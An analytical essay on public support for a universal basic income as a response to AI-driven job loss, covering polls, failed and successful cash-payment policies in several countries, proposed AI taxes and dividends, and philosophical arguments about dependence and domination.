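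In a 2018 Gallup poll, 48% of Americans supported a UBI and 52% opposed it. Of the supporters, 80% wanted companies to pay higher taxes to fund it, but only 46% would pay higher taxes themselves. So about 22% of Americans supported a UBI and were willing to help fund it. In Britain, when Prospect magazine reused questions from an earlier survey but added the cost in tax, support for a UBI fell to one in four.

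A poll question about taxing AI companies avoids this problem, because few respondents would expect to pay the tax themselves. When Blue Rose asked who should pay for a programme to protect workers, 49% of respondents chose the companies that profit most from AI, and 27% chose people with more than $50 million. But AI companies could pass the tax on to everyone else through higher prices, and at present it couldn't raise nearly enough to fund a UBI. The 59% and 62% are therefore good evidence that people would accept money from technology companies, but much weaker evidence that they would accept the taxes a full basic income needs.

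Calling the payment a dividend may help as well. In June 2026, Verasight's *Americans want policymakers to focus on AI* (2026) let 1,000 adults tick as many of seven policies as they liked. A tax on AI companies and data centres, paid out to all Americans as an "AI dividend", came top with 39.9%. Retraining got 37.3% and easier access to unemployment benefits 36.3%, so the three were practically tied given the margin of error of 3.1 points. Still, this is the best result for universal cash against alternatives in any of these polls. People tend to tick fewer policies on a list than they would approve one at a time, so the 39.9% doesn't mean that most people were against the dividend. Some of those who ticked it may have cared more about the tax than the payment.

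| Poll | What people were judging | Payer | In favour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rasmussen Reports, 2025 | Enough for necessities, for every American, if AI eliminates millions of jobs | Big technology companies | 62% |
| Verasight, 2023 | A UBI, with no undecided option | None named | 60% |
| Data for Progress, 2026 | A UBI, alongside other uses of the same tax | AI companies | 59% |
| Gallup, 2018 | A UBI for workers displaced by AI | None named | 48% |
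| Verasight, 2026 | An AI dividend, on a list of seven policies | AI companies and data centres | 40% |
| AP-NORC, 2025 | A UBI with no conditions, with a neutral option | None named | 23% |

### How much, and what opponents would say

None of the questions in the table specified an amount of money. The Argument, a liberal magazine, polled 3,008 registered voters and reported in *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care* (2026) that they would support a job guarantee or a UBI if AI caused the widespread problems people fear. But the magazine's editor, Jerusalem Demsas, pointed out that the answer depends on whether people have $15,000 or $50,000 in mind. The question is still theoretical for most voters, since only 6% named AI as one of their two most important issues.

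Hearing the other side can change people's answers when an issue is this unfamiliar. CSAIP, which develops policies for sharing the gains from AI and works with Blue Rose, tried to allow for this when it tested 79 economic ideas for *What 56,000 Americans told us about AI policy* (2026). People read very short arguments for and against a policy, then had to support or oppose it, with no undecided option. The results are given as *net support*, the percentage in favour minus the percentage against, so a policy with 70% for and 30% against scores +40.

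After people heard the arguments, 61 of the 79 policies still had more supporters than opponents, and the top dozen all scored at least +40. Policies on jobs and training did significantly better than those on income support, taxes or public ownership. This fits the results from Data for Progress and Blue Rose, and it matters more than either because people had heard an objection before answering. CSAIP also found that people particularly liked policies that hold AI companies responsible for the disruption they cause.

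The sample of 56,000 makes chance errors small, but it can't correct for a weak opposing argument. A one-sentence argument against a policy is also much weaker than a real campaign against it. The Economic Security Project's "base income" fell from +10 to −11 on the same scale after a single fact about taxes. CSAIP treats the results as a first reading of how policies compare, and warns that the most popular ones may not be the most effective.

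Giving people more time and a better case can raise support. *Nice idea that people would vote for* (Johnson, Nettle and Johnson, 2026) brings together five British studies with 2,135 participants, some from "red wall" seats, the former Labour strongholds that turned Conservative in 2019. Average support for a basic income was between 69 and 75 on a 100-point scale, mainly because people wanted to reduce poverty. These scores don't measure the percentage of people in favour, since an average of 70 could come from people who are all mildly positive. The studies also used workshops and a method called adversarial co-production, in which opponents of a policy help write arguments that might persuade people like themselves. The results show how popular a basic income could become after a good campaign with no opposing campaign.

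### Fear of AI in 27 countries

If AI made people want a basic income, support should be strongest among workers who expect to lose their jobs to it. In 2024 the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, surveyed more than 27,000 people in 27 countries. About 35% thought that an AI tool such as ChatGPT was likely to take over their job or job opportunities within five years. The share was similar among graduates and people with little education, but it ranged from around 20% in Austria and Estonia to more than half in South Korea and Turkey.

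These are the approximate levels of support for each policy as a response to technological change, after adjusting for age, sex, education, income and job security:

| Policy | People who expect AI to replace them | People who don't |
|---|---|---|
| Robot tax | 60% | 47% |
| Basic income | 55% | 50% |
| Retraining | 53% | Over 60% |

People who fear AI are much more likely than those who don't to support taxing robots, but only slightly more likely to support a basic income. Nearly half of each group wanted better unemployment benefits, with hardly any difference between them. Retraining is more popular among people who don't expect to need it. People about to lose a job would benefit from training only later, and they may doubt that their next occupation will be safe from AI.

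The survey can't prove that fear of AI changed anyone's mind, because there are no earlier figures on the same questions. It suggests that many workers who fear AI would rather keep their jobs than be paid for losing them. In countries with more generous welfare states, people who feared AI were less interested in a basic income or better unemployment benefits, perhaps because existing benefits already protected them, but they supported robot taxes just as much as those elsewhere.

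People who thought that many welfare recipients don't deserve their benefits were more likely to support robot taxes and retraining, and less likely to support a basic income or higher unemployment benefits. People on low incomes were more likely to support the cash payments. People who wanted the government to do more for economic security tended to support all four policies.

This is a problem for a standard argument for universality, that nobody can cheat on a benefit everyone gets. The argument answers people who worry about false claims, but not those who think an adult who could work and chooses not to has no right to the money, since a UBI pays that adult by design. Many of AP-NORC's respondents seem to hold this view, as 62% called personal choices a major reason why people stay poor. Supporters could say that a programmer who lost a job to an AI system made no such choice, which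 may be why questions about AI get more favorable answers than questions about poverty.

### Jobs or income in 64 countries

The preference for work extends beyond the United States. The Collective Intelligence Project's *Built on Shared Knowledge* reports on a survey of 1,041 people in 64 countries, which the nonprofit ran with the Windfall Trust, a group that works on sharing the gains from AI. Participants imagined a future in which AI does most tasks and chose between two societies: one where everyone has a guaranteed job with shorter hours and better conditions, and one where everyone has a guaranteed income and work is no longer central. Perrigo (2026), in *People Want Jobs, Not UBI*, reported for TIME that 52% chose guaranteed jobs, 39% chose guaranteed income and 9% had no preference.

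The headline result is slightly biased against the income society, because the jobs on offer were better than most real ones. Only 27% of participants said their current job was good by their own definition. People in financial difficulty also preferred jobs, except for those who disliked their current job, who were about evenly split. In North America the result was close, at 47% to 41%.

Participants explained their choices in their own words and then voted on each other's explanations. Those who chose jobs mostly wrote about purpose, identity and the company of other people. Some wanted to be self-reliant and have "destiny in my own hands", and some expected that people living on handouts would turn to drink, drugs or video games. Such explanations divided participants sharply. For example, 75% of Indonesians but only 10% of Buddhists agreed that a guaranteed income would breed laziness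 and corruption. People who chose income wrote about freedom and security, and fewer people objected to their reasons. For example, 62% agreed that people can do meaningful things without having to work to survive.

Gina Neff of Cambridge University, who was not involved in the survey, told TIME that people have more confidence in getting ahead through work than in an AI economy giving them a good and stable income. If that's right, some of the 52% doubted that the money would keep coming rather than rejecting the money itself.

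Blue Rose found the same preference when it asked 12,000 Americans to imagine that robots and AI did almost all paid work. Ramamurti reports in *How Americans Feel About a World Without Paid Work* that respondents still preferred a job guarantee to a UBI, although people who had voted Democratic in both 2020 and 2024 leaned towards the UBI. Young people and non-voters were the most enthusiastic about being free to pursue their own interests, but fewer than 30% of them thought it would be good. The largest group of respondents, however, wanted every citizen to own an equal share of the robots and AI systems, and Trump voters also preferred broad sharing to private ownership. Many of these people apparently want both a job and a share of the profits, but they can't say so when asked to choose between a job guarantee and a UBI.

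### Public services or cash

The Collective Intelligence Project also asked what people would want for their community if AI automated many jobs. Free public services such as healthcare, education and housing came first with 57%, and direct cash came last with 10%. But when it asked how a global fund for AI wealth should deliver its money, 67% wanted cash sent straight to people, and only 9% wanted government grants or better public services.

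The Collective Intelligence Project suspects that people want public services but don't trust public institutions to provide them. Of the participants, 27% trusted their government to do what is right and 56% distrusted it. Their most common worry about an AI wealth fund was corruption, which 49% mentioned, followed by government interference at 32%.

Distrust is a plausible explanation, but the two questions differ in other ways. A voter might reasonably want their own country to build hospitals and a distant global fund to send money, even if they trusted both. A better test would be whether people who trust their government still want the fund to pay in cash.

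The 67% figure does not measure support for a UBI either, because if money were limited, 55% would give more to fewer people in real need, and 64% would start with the poorest regions even if AI had not caused their poverty. Those preferences are closer to a guaranteed income. Yet the most popular reason for sharing AI's wealth, chosen by 46%, was that AI is built on shared human knowledge, which would seem to entitle everyone to a payment. Another 32% saw the money as compensation for lost jobs. Only 13% thought that AI companies owed people for using their personal data, so the argument that people should be paid for their data work has little appeal.

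The Collective Intelligence Project says its sample doesn't represent the world. It recruited people through Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in research, so everyone had reliable internet access. Two thirds of the participants were under 35, most lived in cities, and 98% came across AI at least once a week. The survey averaged 16 people per country, too few to describe opinion in any one country, and the groups of Buddhists and of people over 55 were probably small too. If older people elsewhere are as wary of a UBI as they seem to be in the United States, the true preference for jobs could be larger than 52% to 39%.

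If distrust of government explains why people wanted the fund to pay them directly, a national UBI would only partly satisfy them. The money would bypass the officials who run hospitals and schools, but politicians would still decide how much to pay and whether to keep paying it.

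## Why have voters and governments so rarely adopted it?

In June 2016 Switzerland held the first national vote on a basic income, and 76.9% of voters rejected it. No country yet pays all its people enough to live on. The Marshall Islands pays everyone, but only about $200 a quarter. Governments have been much more willing to give people cash when the payments were temporary or went to a group that voters already wanted to help.

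### Nixon's Family Assistance Plan

President Richard Nixon proposed the Family Assistance Plan, a negative income tax for families with children, in August 1969. It guaranteed a family of four $1,600 a year, or roughly $14,000 in today's money. A family could earn $720 before the payment shrank by 50 cents for each further dollar, so the payment stopped at earnings of $3,920. Adults had to register for work or training unless they were looking after a young child, so even this plan was conditional.

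The House of Representatives passed Nixon's Family Assistance Plan by 243 votes to 155 in April 1970, but the Senate Finance Committee rejected it by 10 to 6 that November. Conservatives objected that it would put millions more people on welfare. John Williams, a Republican senator, showed that some families would end up poorer if they earned more, because they would also lose food stamps, medical care and public housing. The National Welfare Rights Organization, which represented mothers on welfare, opposed the plan's work rule and wanted $5,500 a year. Many of its members lived in northern states that already paid more than the plan's $1,600. Some liberal senators voted with the conservatives.

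The House passed a revised version in 1971, and the Senate dropped it the next year. Congress kept one part, a guaranteed minimum income for elderly, blind or disabled people. Few people expected them to work, so the argument about incentives that had defeated the rest of the plan hardly applied to them.

### Two referendums

The Swiss proposal would have put a basic income in the constitution and left the amount to parliament. Campaigners suggested 2,500 francs a month for adults and 625 for children. They argued that machines would take over more work and that people should be free to do useful unpaid work. The government put the gross cost at 208 billion francs a year. It thought a levy on wages and savings on existing benefits could cover most of this, but about 25 billion would have to come from higher taxes or spending cuts. It also warned that people on low wages would have little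 reason to work. Both chambers of parliament opposed the plan by large majorities.

Cost can explain much of the Swiss result, but not Hamburg's. In October 2025 the city voted against a three-year trial of basic income for 2,000 residents, with 62.6% opposed. The whole trial would have cost about €50 million, or less than €30 for each person in the city. Supporters wanted evidence before any national decision. Opponents replied that researchers had already run enough trials and that the city had better uses for the money.

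Hamburg's voters narrowly approved a stricter climate target on the same day they rejected the basic income trial, so they were not rejecting everything on the ballot. Some may have thought another trial pointless, others that it was a step towards a policy they opposed, and turnout was only about 44%. Still, if most voters had been curious about a basic income and worried only about its cost, a cheap trial should have done better.

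### Cancellations and bans

A new government ended Ontario's basic income pilot without a referendum. The province's Liberal government had enrolled about 4,000 people on low incomes and promised them three years of payments, worth up to C$16,989 a year for a single person, minus half of any earnings. The Progressive Conservatives said during the 2018 election campaign that they would let the pilot finish. They won in June and cancelled it at the end of July, saying it was expensive and discouraged work. The last payments went out in March 2019, before researchers could measure most of the results. Participants who had enrolled in college or signed a lease because of the promise had no way to enforce it.

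In the United States, cities and counties started most of the guaranteed-income pilots, and some states have stopped them from starting more. Arkansas banned such programs in 2023, and Idaho, Iowa and South Dakota followed in 2024. Supporters of the bans said public money shouldn't go to people who could work but don't have to. Opponents said local governments should decide for themselves, particularly when the money came from donors or federal grants. In Texas, Harris County, which includes Houston, planned to give about 1,900 poor households $500 a month. The state's attorney general argued that the Texas constitution forbids giving public money away, and the Texas Supreme Court blocked the payments in 2024.

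These laws save little money, because the pilots they stop reach only a few hundred or a few thousand people. Their main effect is to keep the idea of a basic income from spreading. Legislators may have learned that pilots could spread it from the organisers, who openly hoped that local successes would build support for a national programme.

### The cash that did pass

In March 2020 the US Senate voted 96 to 0 for a relief law that sent most adults $1,200, with no work requirement. The pandemic made this possible, partly because governments wanted people to stay at home, so the usual complaint that cash discourages work carried little weight. The tax authority, the Internal Revenue Service, also had bank details for millions of people already and could pay them within weeks. The agreement didn't last, and a year later the law that authorised the third round of cheques passed without a single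 Republican vote.

The same law expanded the child tax credit. From July to December 2021, the IRS sent most parents $250 or $300 a month for each child, including parents with no earnings, who had previously received little or nothing. Child poverty, on the official measure that counts taxes and benefits, fell to 5.2% in 2021 and rose to 12.4% in 2022 after the payments and other pandemic relief had ended. The House passed a bill to continue the monthly payments, but the Senate was split 50–50 and every Republican opposed the bill. Joe Manchin, a Democrat from West Virginia, wanted a work requirement and refused to support it, so the payments lapsed.

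People do defend cash they are used to receiving, as Alaska's dividend shows. In a 1999 advisory vote, 83% of Alaskan voters opposed using some of the oil fund's earnings to help balance the state's budget, which many feared would reduce their dividends. But the dividend continues unless politicians act to cut it, while the child payments needed Congress to renew them. One reluctant senator was enough to block that renewal, but he could not have repealed a permanent payment on his own.

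Ireland's income for artists also began as a response to the pandemic, which had closed theatres and concert halls. More than 9,000 people applied, and in 2022 the government chose 2,000 eligible artists by lottery to receive €325 a week. An official evaluation estimated that society gained €1.39 for each euro spent, although much of that was an estimated cash value for the artists' improved wellbeing. The budget of October 2025 included money for a permanent successor. The scheme costs about €34 million a year, and paying every Irish adult the same amount would cost roughly 2,000 times as much, before counting any money recovered through extra tax.

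| Policy | Began in an emergency? | Who would get money | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| Family Assistance Plan | No | Poor families with children | The Senate blocked it |
| Swiss basic income | No | Everyone | Voters rejected it |
| Ontario's pilot | No | 4,000 people on low incomes | A new government cancelled it |
| Hamburg's trial | No | 2,000 residents | Voters rejected it |
| US pandemic cheques | Yes | Most adults and children | Three rounds, then none |
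| US monthly child payments | Yes | Most parents | Lapsed after six months |
| Irish artists' income | Yes | 2,000 artists | Became permanent |

Choosing a small group clearly isn't enough, since Ontario's pilot and Hamburg's trial were small too. It seems to help more if voters think the group deserves support, as with artists whose venues the government had closed. It also helps to have an existing agency that can run the payments. The Scottish government studied a basic income pilot and concluded in 2020 that it couldn't run one without help from the British tax and benefit authorities, which it doesn't control. But there are only seven cases, and the ones that passed had several advantages at once, so it's impossible to tell from them which advantage mattered most.

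### How a popular idea loses

A UBI gives almost everyone a little and requires a very large tax. An accountant might receive $12,000 and pay another $10,500 in tax, for a net gain of $1,500. The tax is certain, but the accountant has to trust a future government to keep sending the money. Few people would go to a demonstration for that. An Irish artist who stands to gain €16,900 a year from a basic income for artists has a strong reason to lobby for it, and can do so through arts organisations that already know the minister. The people who would pay most for a UBI are also well organised.

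Supporters disagree about what to do with existing benefits. Many on the left want a UBI on top of them. Some on the right, such as the American writer Charles Murray, want it to replace nearly all of them. Suppose that in a parliament of 100 members, 35 want the left's version, 20 want the right's and 45 want neither. A poll could find that 55 members support a basic income, yet the left's bill would get only 35 votes and the right's only 20. A compromise could still pass if both groups preferred it to no law at all, but in 1970 some of Nixon's critics on the left preferred no law to a compromise.

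Trade unions have their own reasons for caution. They bargain over wages and working conditions, and in several Nordic countries they are closely linked to the funds that pay unemployment insurance, which gives workers a reason to join a union. The largest Finnish union federation, SAK, opposed a national basic income as far too expensive and a step in the wrong direction. However, Andy Stern, who once led one of the largest American unions, became a prominent supporter.

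Welfare agencies may resist a UBI because they could lose staff and authority if nobody had to prove that they were poor or looking for work. Not all of them do, and Finland's social insurance agency designed and ran that country's trial. A bigger obstacle is probably that a UBI would force a government to rewrite its pensions, disability benefits, housing support and taxes together. Every group that might lose from one of those changes could then oppose the whole plan.

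Supporters also have to persuade politicians to make UBI a priority. A government can pass only a limited number of difficult laws in a term, and Blue Rose found that only 17% of Americans put direct income support first. A minister who spends two years on a UBI may please many voters slightly and still lose an election over hospitals or prices.

### Germany drops the name and keeps the question

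Karsten Wildberger, Germany's digital minister, said in March 2026 that a UBI could be part of the answer to AI's effects on jobs. But he warned, as osna.fm reported, that people can't stay at home watching videos endlessly "without going mad". By October he had stopped using the term "unconditional basic income" because people already associated too much with it, though he still wanted to examine the concept closely, according to Unternehmen-Heute's *Wildberger will Grundeinkommens-Konzept weiter prüfen*. He wants to tax AI revenue, but mainly to pay for retraining and moving workers into new jobs. In *Experten zerlegen Vorstoß zur KI-Steuer* (Kipper, 2026), experts said such a tax would hurt smaller companies and German competitiveness without fixing the real causes of the welfare system's problems.

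Chancellor Friedrich Merz belongs to the centre-right CDU, which usually opposes basic income. When a journalist asked him about it in November, he committed himself to very little. He said that he had always been somewhat reserved and saw many disadvantages, but that AI would change work so fundamentally that Germans would have to think about such questions in the coming years. Walsroder Zeitung's *KI frisst Arbeitsplätze* (2026) called this a hint of sympathy. *AI, the Future of Work* (Mureithi, 2026), an article for BIEN, went further and reported that Merz thought basic income deserved serious consideration.

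Merz would find a payment without conditions hard to sell, partly because he campaigned against a much more modest benefit. In 2023 an earlier government introduced *Bürgergeld* ("citizen's money"), a means-tested benefit with softer rules for jobseekers. Before it started, 58% of Germans called it a rather bad idea and 35% a rather good one, according to OSW (2026), a Polish research institute. In the same survey, 68% agreed with the CDU that it gave unemployed people too little incentive to look for work. In the 2025 election campaign, Merz promised to replace it with something stricter.

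The German coalition's policy on AI and work is training. Bärbel Bas, the Social Democratic labour minister, expects AI to reorganise jobs more than destroy them, and wants nearly two thirds of adults aged 25 to 64 to receive training in AI tools at work, as Logan reports in *How is the German gov't planning to regulate AI at work?* Andrea Nahles, the head of the federal employment agency, expects AI to eliminate about 800,000 jobs over 15 years and create a similar number. If that forecast is right, the displacement will be temporary, and training is a reasonable answer for workers who can move into the new jobs.

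### Britain and the United States

In Britain, Jason Stockwood raised the idea of a UBI in January 2026, having earlier suggested taxing technology companies to pay for one. Rogelberg reported that the government was weighing the idea, but Stockwood told the *Financial Times* only that people in government were talking about it, and it was not official policy. The government has not introduced a scheme since.

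The Trump administration has shown more interest in owning part of AI companies than in a basic income. *Trump to meet with AI executives as he explores public stake* (Datoc, 2026) reported that the White House was exploring a public stake in the industry in June 2026. Elon Musk predicted a "universal high income" at the White House in September, but that was his own forecast (Stanciuc, 2026, *"AI, or SI, pardon me" will give you better healthcare*). In 2025, David Sacks, then advising President Trump on AI, dismissed a future in which people live on government benefits as a fantasy of the left.

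Leading Democrats want to tax AI too, but few propose spending the money on a UBI. *A new bill would tax AI tokens to fund jobs* (Osmonbekov, 2026) describes a bill from Representatives Greg Casar, Sara Jacobs and Valerie Foushee. The bill would charge AI companies 2% of the value of their tokens or 3% of their AI revenue, whichever raises more, and the rates would rise once unemployment passed 5%. The money would create jobs in housing construction, infrastructure, childcare and elder care. Senators Ron Wyden and Elizabeth Warren also want to spend AI taxes on workers. Senator Bernie Sanders wants the public to take shares in the largest AI companies, and OpenAI has also proposed a public wealth fund.

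Bills with support from both parties are more modest. One would require better records of layoffs in which AI played a substantial part, and another would give companies a tax credit of up to $2,500 a year for each employee they train in AI.

Democrats won control of Congress in November 2026 after a campaign focused on the economy and the cost of living. Within weeks, the American Enterprise Institute published *UBI Breeds Dependence and Restricts Opportunity* (2026), so at least some conservatives think the idea is worth opposing again. But Trump can veto bills until January 2029, and most bills need 60 votes in the Senate, so a national UBI is very unlikely before then unless the economy changes sharply.

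### What earlier shocks led to

During the Great Depression, about a quarter of American workers were unemployed. Francis Townsend, a retired doctor in California, proposed paying $200 a month to everyone over 60 who gave up work and spent the money within the month. Perhaps two million people joined clubs to support the plan. Congress instead passed the Social Security Act of 1935, which tied pensions to past earnings and set up unemployment insurance. President Franklin Roosevelt's government also hired millions of people for public works. Public pressure for cash payments probably helped pass the pensions, but the laws that followed kept income closely linked to work.

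Later shocks followed a similar pattern. After the 2008 financial crisis, Congress extended unemployment benefits to as long as 99 weeks in some states, then let the extensions expire. When Chinese imports closed American factories, the main targeted help was Trade Adjustment Assistance, which reached few of the people affected. The economist David Autor and colleagues found that the places hit hardest by these imports tended to replace moderate members of Congress with more partisan ones. Anger about lost jobs can therefore change who wins elections without leading to a basic income, and in this case it also increased support for tariffs.

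The pandemic led Spain to create a permanent national minimum income, which parliament approved in June 2020 by 297 votes to none, with the far-right party Vox abstaining. Newspapers often called it a basic income, but it is a means-tested payment for poor households.

AI job loss may also be harder to see than any of these shocks. In one week of March 2020, 3.3 million Americans filed new claims for unemployment benefit, while Goldman estimated AI's effect in mid-2026 at a net loss of 11,000 jobs a month. A graduate who never gets hired isn't part of a visible factory closure, and may not know that AI was the reason. Workers who do blame AI may ask for something other than a basic income. In the OECD's survey, they were much keener than other people on robot taxes but only slightly keener on a basic income.

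A sudden wave of layoffs would probably bring longer unemployment benefits and one-off cheques, as in 2020, and perhaps public jobs. A permanent UBI would have its best chance if a decline were so deep and long that these measures visibly failed, but even that might not be enough. Greece lost about a quarter of its output after 2008, and unemployment stayed above 20% for years while most unemployed people received no benefits. In 2017 it introduced a national minimum income, but only for poor households. Greece was deep in debt and depended on foreign lenders, so its choice is weak evidence of what voters would want in a country that AI was making richer.

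### Alex Bores's AI dividend

Some supporters want to pass a law before the job losses happen. The economist Ioana Marinescu worries that people who get rich from AI will later ask why they should pay for everyone else's problems. She told Rogelberg that "we don't yet know exactly who wins, who loses", so more people have reason to want insurance now.

Alex Bores, a New York state legislator who ran for Congress in 2026, turned this argument into a plan. His "AI dividend" would make direct payments to Americans only "if and when AI meaningfully displaces American workers", according to the policy memo quoted in Axios' *Alex Bores rolls out "AI dividend" plan to share AI wealth* (2026). He compares it to fire insurance, which people buy without expecting their house to burn down. The plan would also fund training and government oversight of AI.

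Bores, in *AI Is Moving Fast*, lists three possible triggers: a sustained fall in the share of people working or looking for work, falling relative pay in affected industries, or a rapid rise in productivity from AI without matching job growth. The money would come from three places:

- **A token tax.** Companies would pay a modest tax on commercial use of AI, so revenue would grow as they used more of it.
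- **Warrants.** The government would get the right to buy shares in leading AI companies at a price well above today's. If a share costs $100 now and the warrant sets a price of $300, the warrant pays nothing unless the share passes $300. If the share reaches $1,000, the warrant is worth $700.
- **Changes to business taxes.** Companies could write off less of their AI investment when it leads to less work, and hiring people would become cheaper.

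Under the plan, today's voters wouldn't have to pay for a full UBI, and it addresses the complaint that mass unemployment hasn't happened. But its triggers would be hard to set. A sensitive trigger could start payments for the wrong reason, such as a labour force shrinking through retirement or lower immigration, while a strict one might miss years of weak hiring. Warrants pay out when share prices are high, which may not be when people are losing their jobs. Bores's essay also gives no payment amount, so nobody can tell whether the revenue would cover it.

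Bores lost the June primary to Micah Lasher (CBS News, *Assemblyman Micah Lasher wins crowded Democratic House primary in NY-12*, 2026). Political groups funded by AI investors and executives had spent heavily against Bores. Voters had many other reasons to choose between the candidates, so the result is weak evidence of what they thought of the dividend. Kirsten Herrmann of the German charity Mein Grundeinkommen, whom Mureithi cites, objects to waiting for a trigger at all, because she thinks people should have a secure income before a crisis starts.

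Automatic triggers can survive in American law. Since 1970 a federal programme has added weeks of unemployment benefit in states where unemployment rises far enough. But its triggers have often switched on too late or off too early, and in most recessions since then Congress has had to pass extra help.

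## Does an unconditional payment make a person more dependent or less?

Critics of a basic income say it would make people dependent, and supporters say it would make them independent, but they often mean different things by dependence. One claim is that people who get money without working lose the habit of supporting themselves. Another is that people who rely on someone else for their income are in that person's power. Someone can be dependent in one sense but not the other. An heir with a trust fund may never learn to hold down a job but answers to nobody. A nurse who has worked for thirty years may be afraid to contradict the managers of the only hospital in town.

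### The habit of self-support

Conservatives argue that an unconditional payment could weaken the habit of working, as well as lead people to take time off. People learn that habit partly by having to work and partly by watching adults who do. Someone who can live without a job at 19 may skip the dull early jobs that teach punctuality and lead to better ones, and each year out of work makes employers more reluctant to hire them. If many people in a neighbourhood do this, their children may grow up without expecting to work. This damage would take a generation to appear, so a three-year trial on adults who already have the habit wouldn't detect it.

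There is some evidence that children copy their parents' reliance on benefits. In Norway, people who appeal against a refused disability benefit get a judge more or less at random, and some judges are more lenient than others. The economists Gordon Dahl, Andreas Kostøl and Magne Mogstad found that when a parent won an appeal because of a lenient judge, their adult children became 6 percentage points more likely to claim the benefit within five years and 12 points more likely within ten. But the children may have learned how to claim rather than lost the wish to work.

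Conservatives disagree about the remedy. The political scientist Lawrence Mead wanted the state to keep helping poor people but to supervise them and require work in return. Charles Murray argued in his 1984 book *Losing Ground* that American welfare made it sensible not to work, and he later proposed replacing welfare with a basic income.

The usual reply to the dependency argument is that means-tested benefits discourage work more than unconditional ones. For much of its history, the main American welfare programme for single mothers cut the benefit by about a dollar for each dollar a mother earned. Leaving aside deductions, a mother who took a job paying $400 a month gained nothing. With a UBI funded by a 30% tax, she would keep $280. Trial results are consistent with this argument, as the means-tested payment in Barcelona reduced employment much more than OpenResearch's unconditional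 one.

This is a good reply to people who want to keep today's benefits, but not to Mead, who would require claimants to work. A UBI would also go to people who would never have claimed welfare, such as a 19-year-old from a comfortable family. It would slightly reduce everyone's need to work, whereas welfare greatly reduces that need for a small number of people.

In Finland's trial, most unemployed people kept using employment services even when nobody could make them look for work. In the first year, 65% of recipients drew up an employment plan with an official, compared with 70% of the comparison group, according to *Policy feedback and voter turnout* (Hirvonen, Schafer and Tukiainen, 2024). Recipients spent an average of 97 days in training and other employment schemes, compared with 110 for the comparison group, though some may have joined because the schemes paid a little extra.

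The cash doesn't seem to have lowered people's opinion of work either. Recipients in the American trial worked slightly less, but OpenResearch reports that their score on an index of how much they valued work rose by 2%. They were also more likely to support work requirements for Medicaid. In interviews, people who had found jobs during the trial tended to credit their own effort and to say that others would waste the money. Broockman (2024), one of the researchers, suggested that recipients stressed work because they didn't want to look like people who would misuse the cash.

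None of this shows how a payment affects children who grow up with it. The Eastern Cherokee payments are a better test. They kept children in the poorest families in school for longer, which suggests the money did not make them much less ambitious. But the payments were too small to live on, so nobody yet knows how children would turn out if they never needed to earn a living.

### Pettit on freedom and power

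The second claim is about being in someone's power, which the philosopher Philip Pettit calls *domination*. One person dominates another if they can interfere in the other's choices at will and with impunity, even if they never do. Suppose a warehouse manager dislikes trade unions and can sack staff for any reason. The manager has never sacked anyone over a union, but a worker who needs the job still leaves a union leaflet in the car rather than bring it into work. Pettit would say this worker is less free, because they can support a union only as long as the manager allows it. An older view of freedom counts only actual interference, so on that view the worker is no less free.

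In *Domination and Subordination*, Pettit (2026) explains domination by starting with particular choices, because a person can be dominated in one choice and not in another, although the harm to the person is what matters. For example, a tenant may have nothing to fear from the landlord about politics but a lot to fear about keeping a dog.

There are two main ways to escape domination. One is a rule that punishes interference, such as a law against sacking people for joining a union. The other is the ability to leave the relationship. A worker with twenty possible employers depends on having a job but not on any particular boss, and a boss who bullies good staff will lose them. A person can therefore be dependent without being dominated, just as most people depend on shops for food but don't have to take orders from any shopkeeper.

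### The power to say no

As Neves and Merrill point out, someone who urgently needs a job and has few options may have to accept terms that give the employer sweeping power over them. An income from elsewhere makes that need less urgent. Two philosophers who support a basic income have built different theories of freedom on this point.

Philippe Van Parijs bases his case on "real freedom", the freedom to do whatever one might want to do. More money lets people do more things, so he favours the highest basic income an economy can sustain, even for someone who wants to surf all day. Widerquist (2011), in *Why we demand an unconditional basic income*, thinks this argument supports too many policies. A guaranteed job, a new railway or free public services would also let people do more, and nobody knows how to add up these freedoms and show that cash provides the most. The highest sustainable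 payment might also be too low to live on.

Widerquist proposes something narrower, the power to say no. People are free if they can refuse to serve anyone else and still meet their basic needs. The amount is therefore crucial, because a payment that covers food but not rent may help, but the recipient still has to work for someone. The payment must also be unconditional, because otherwise whoever sets the conditions can force recipients to do what they want. Widerquist has in mind a worker with an unacceptable job, a parent whose spouse controls the family's money, and a disabled person dealing with an intrusive welfare office.

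Widerquist also responds to the complaint that recipients would live off other people's work. Like Thomas Paine, he thinks property owners owe everyone else compensation, because people could once live by hunting and gathering on land that nobody owned, whereas anyone without property now has to work for someone who has some. But hunter-gatherers still had to find food, so people lost only the chance to work for themselves. It isn't obvious that compensation for that loss should be enough to live on without working.

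Finland's trial gives a small example of how an unconditional payment can let people say no to an official. The employment service didn't know who was in the trial, so it kept sending notices to people in both groups who had broken its rules. About 10% of the basic-income recipients and 8% of the comparison group got one. Members of the comparison group who got a notice could lose their unemployment benefit, but the notices had no effect on recipients because their payment didn't depend on the employment service.

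Unemployment insurance can protect workers against an employer better than a basic income does. Drugge (2025), in *Would a Universal Basic Income Advance Republican Liberty?*, argues that people judge the loss of a job by how far their income would fall, as well as by whether they would end up poor. In OECD countries, insurance replaces an average of 65% of take-home pay for a single person who earned two thirds of the average wage. If that worker took home $3,000 a month, they would lose $1,050. With a basic income of $1,000 and no insurance, they would lose all $3,000, because the basic income doesn't go up when the wage stops. They may not starve, but they could lose their home, which gives their manager power over them.

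But a worker can't be sure that an official will approve an insurance claim, and one who doubts it enough gets no courage from the insurance. Drugge therefore expects a UBI to help mainly people whom insurance serves badly, such as gig workers, and thinks that replacing insurance with a UBI would leave many other workers more vulnerable to their employers. Providing both would avoid this trade-off but cost more.

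### One payer instead of many employers

Taylor, in *Donation without Domination*, accepts Pettit's idea of freedom but doubts that a UBI is the best way to protect it. Employers compete for workers, but there is only one state to pay a UBI. Taylor cites research finding that each dollar of public spending on the poor reduces private giving by 50 to 73 cents, so poor people get more help but from fewer sources. Voters who see healthy adults living on the payment for years may decide to attach conditions. A constitutional guarantee would make that harder, but it would also make a UBI harder to pass.

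The town of Pullman, Illinois, shows how much control a single benefactor can have over people's lives. George Pullman, who made railway carriages, built it for his workers in the early 1880s, with indoor plumbing, free schools and a lake. Most working families lived in much worse conditions. But Pullman also banned alcohol, had homes inspected for cleanliness, restricted what people could say and print, and kept out other charities, which might have given the residents another source of help.

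Taylor would prefer many charities to compete for recipients, with government subsidies and rules against collusion. Anyone treated badly by one charity could then go to another. But voters could cut the subsidies just as they could cut a UBI. Some people might also find no charity willing to help them. Taylor suggests anti-discrimination rules and a public option for them, which would bring back some of the officials the plan was meant to avoid.

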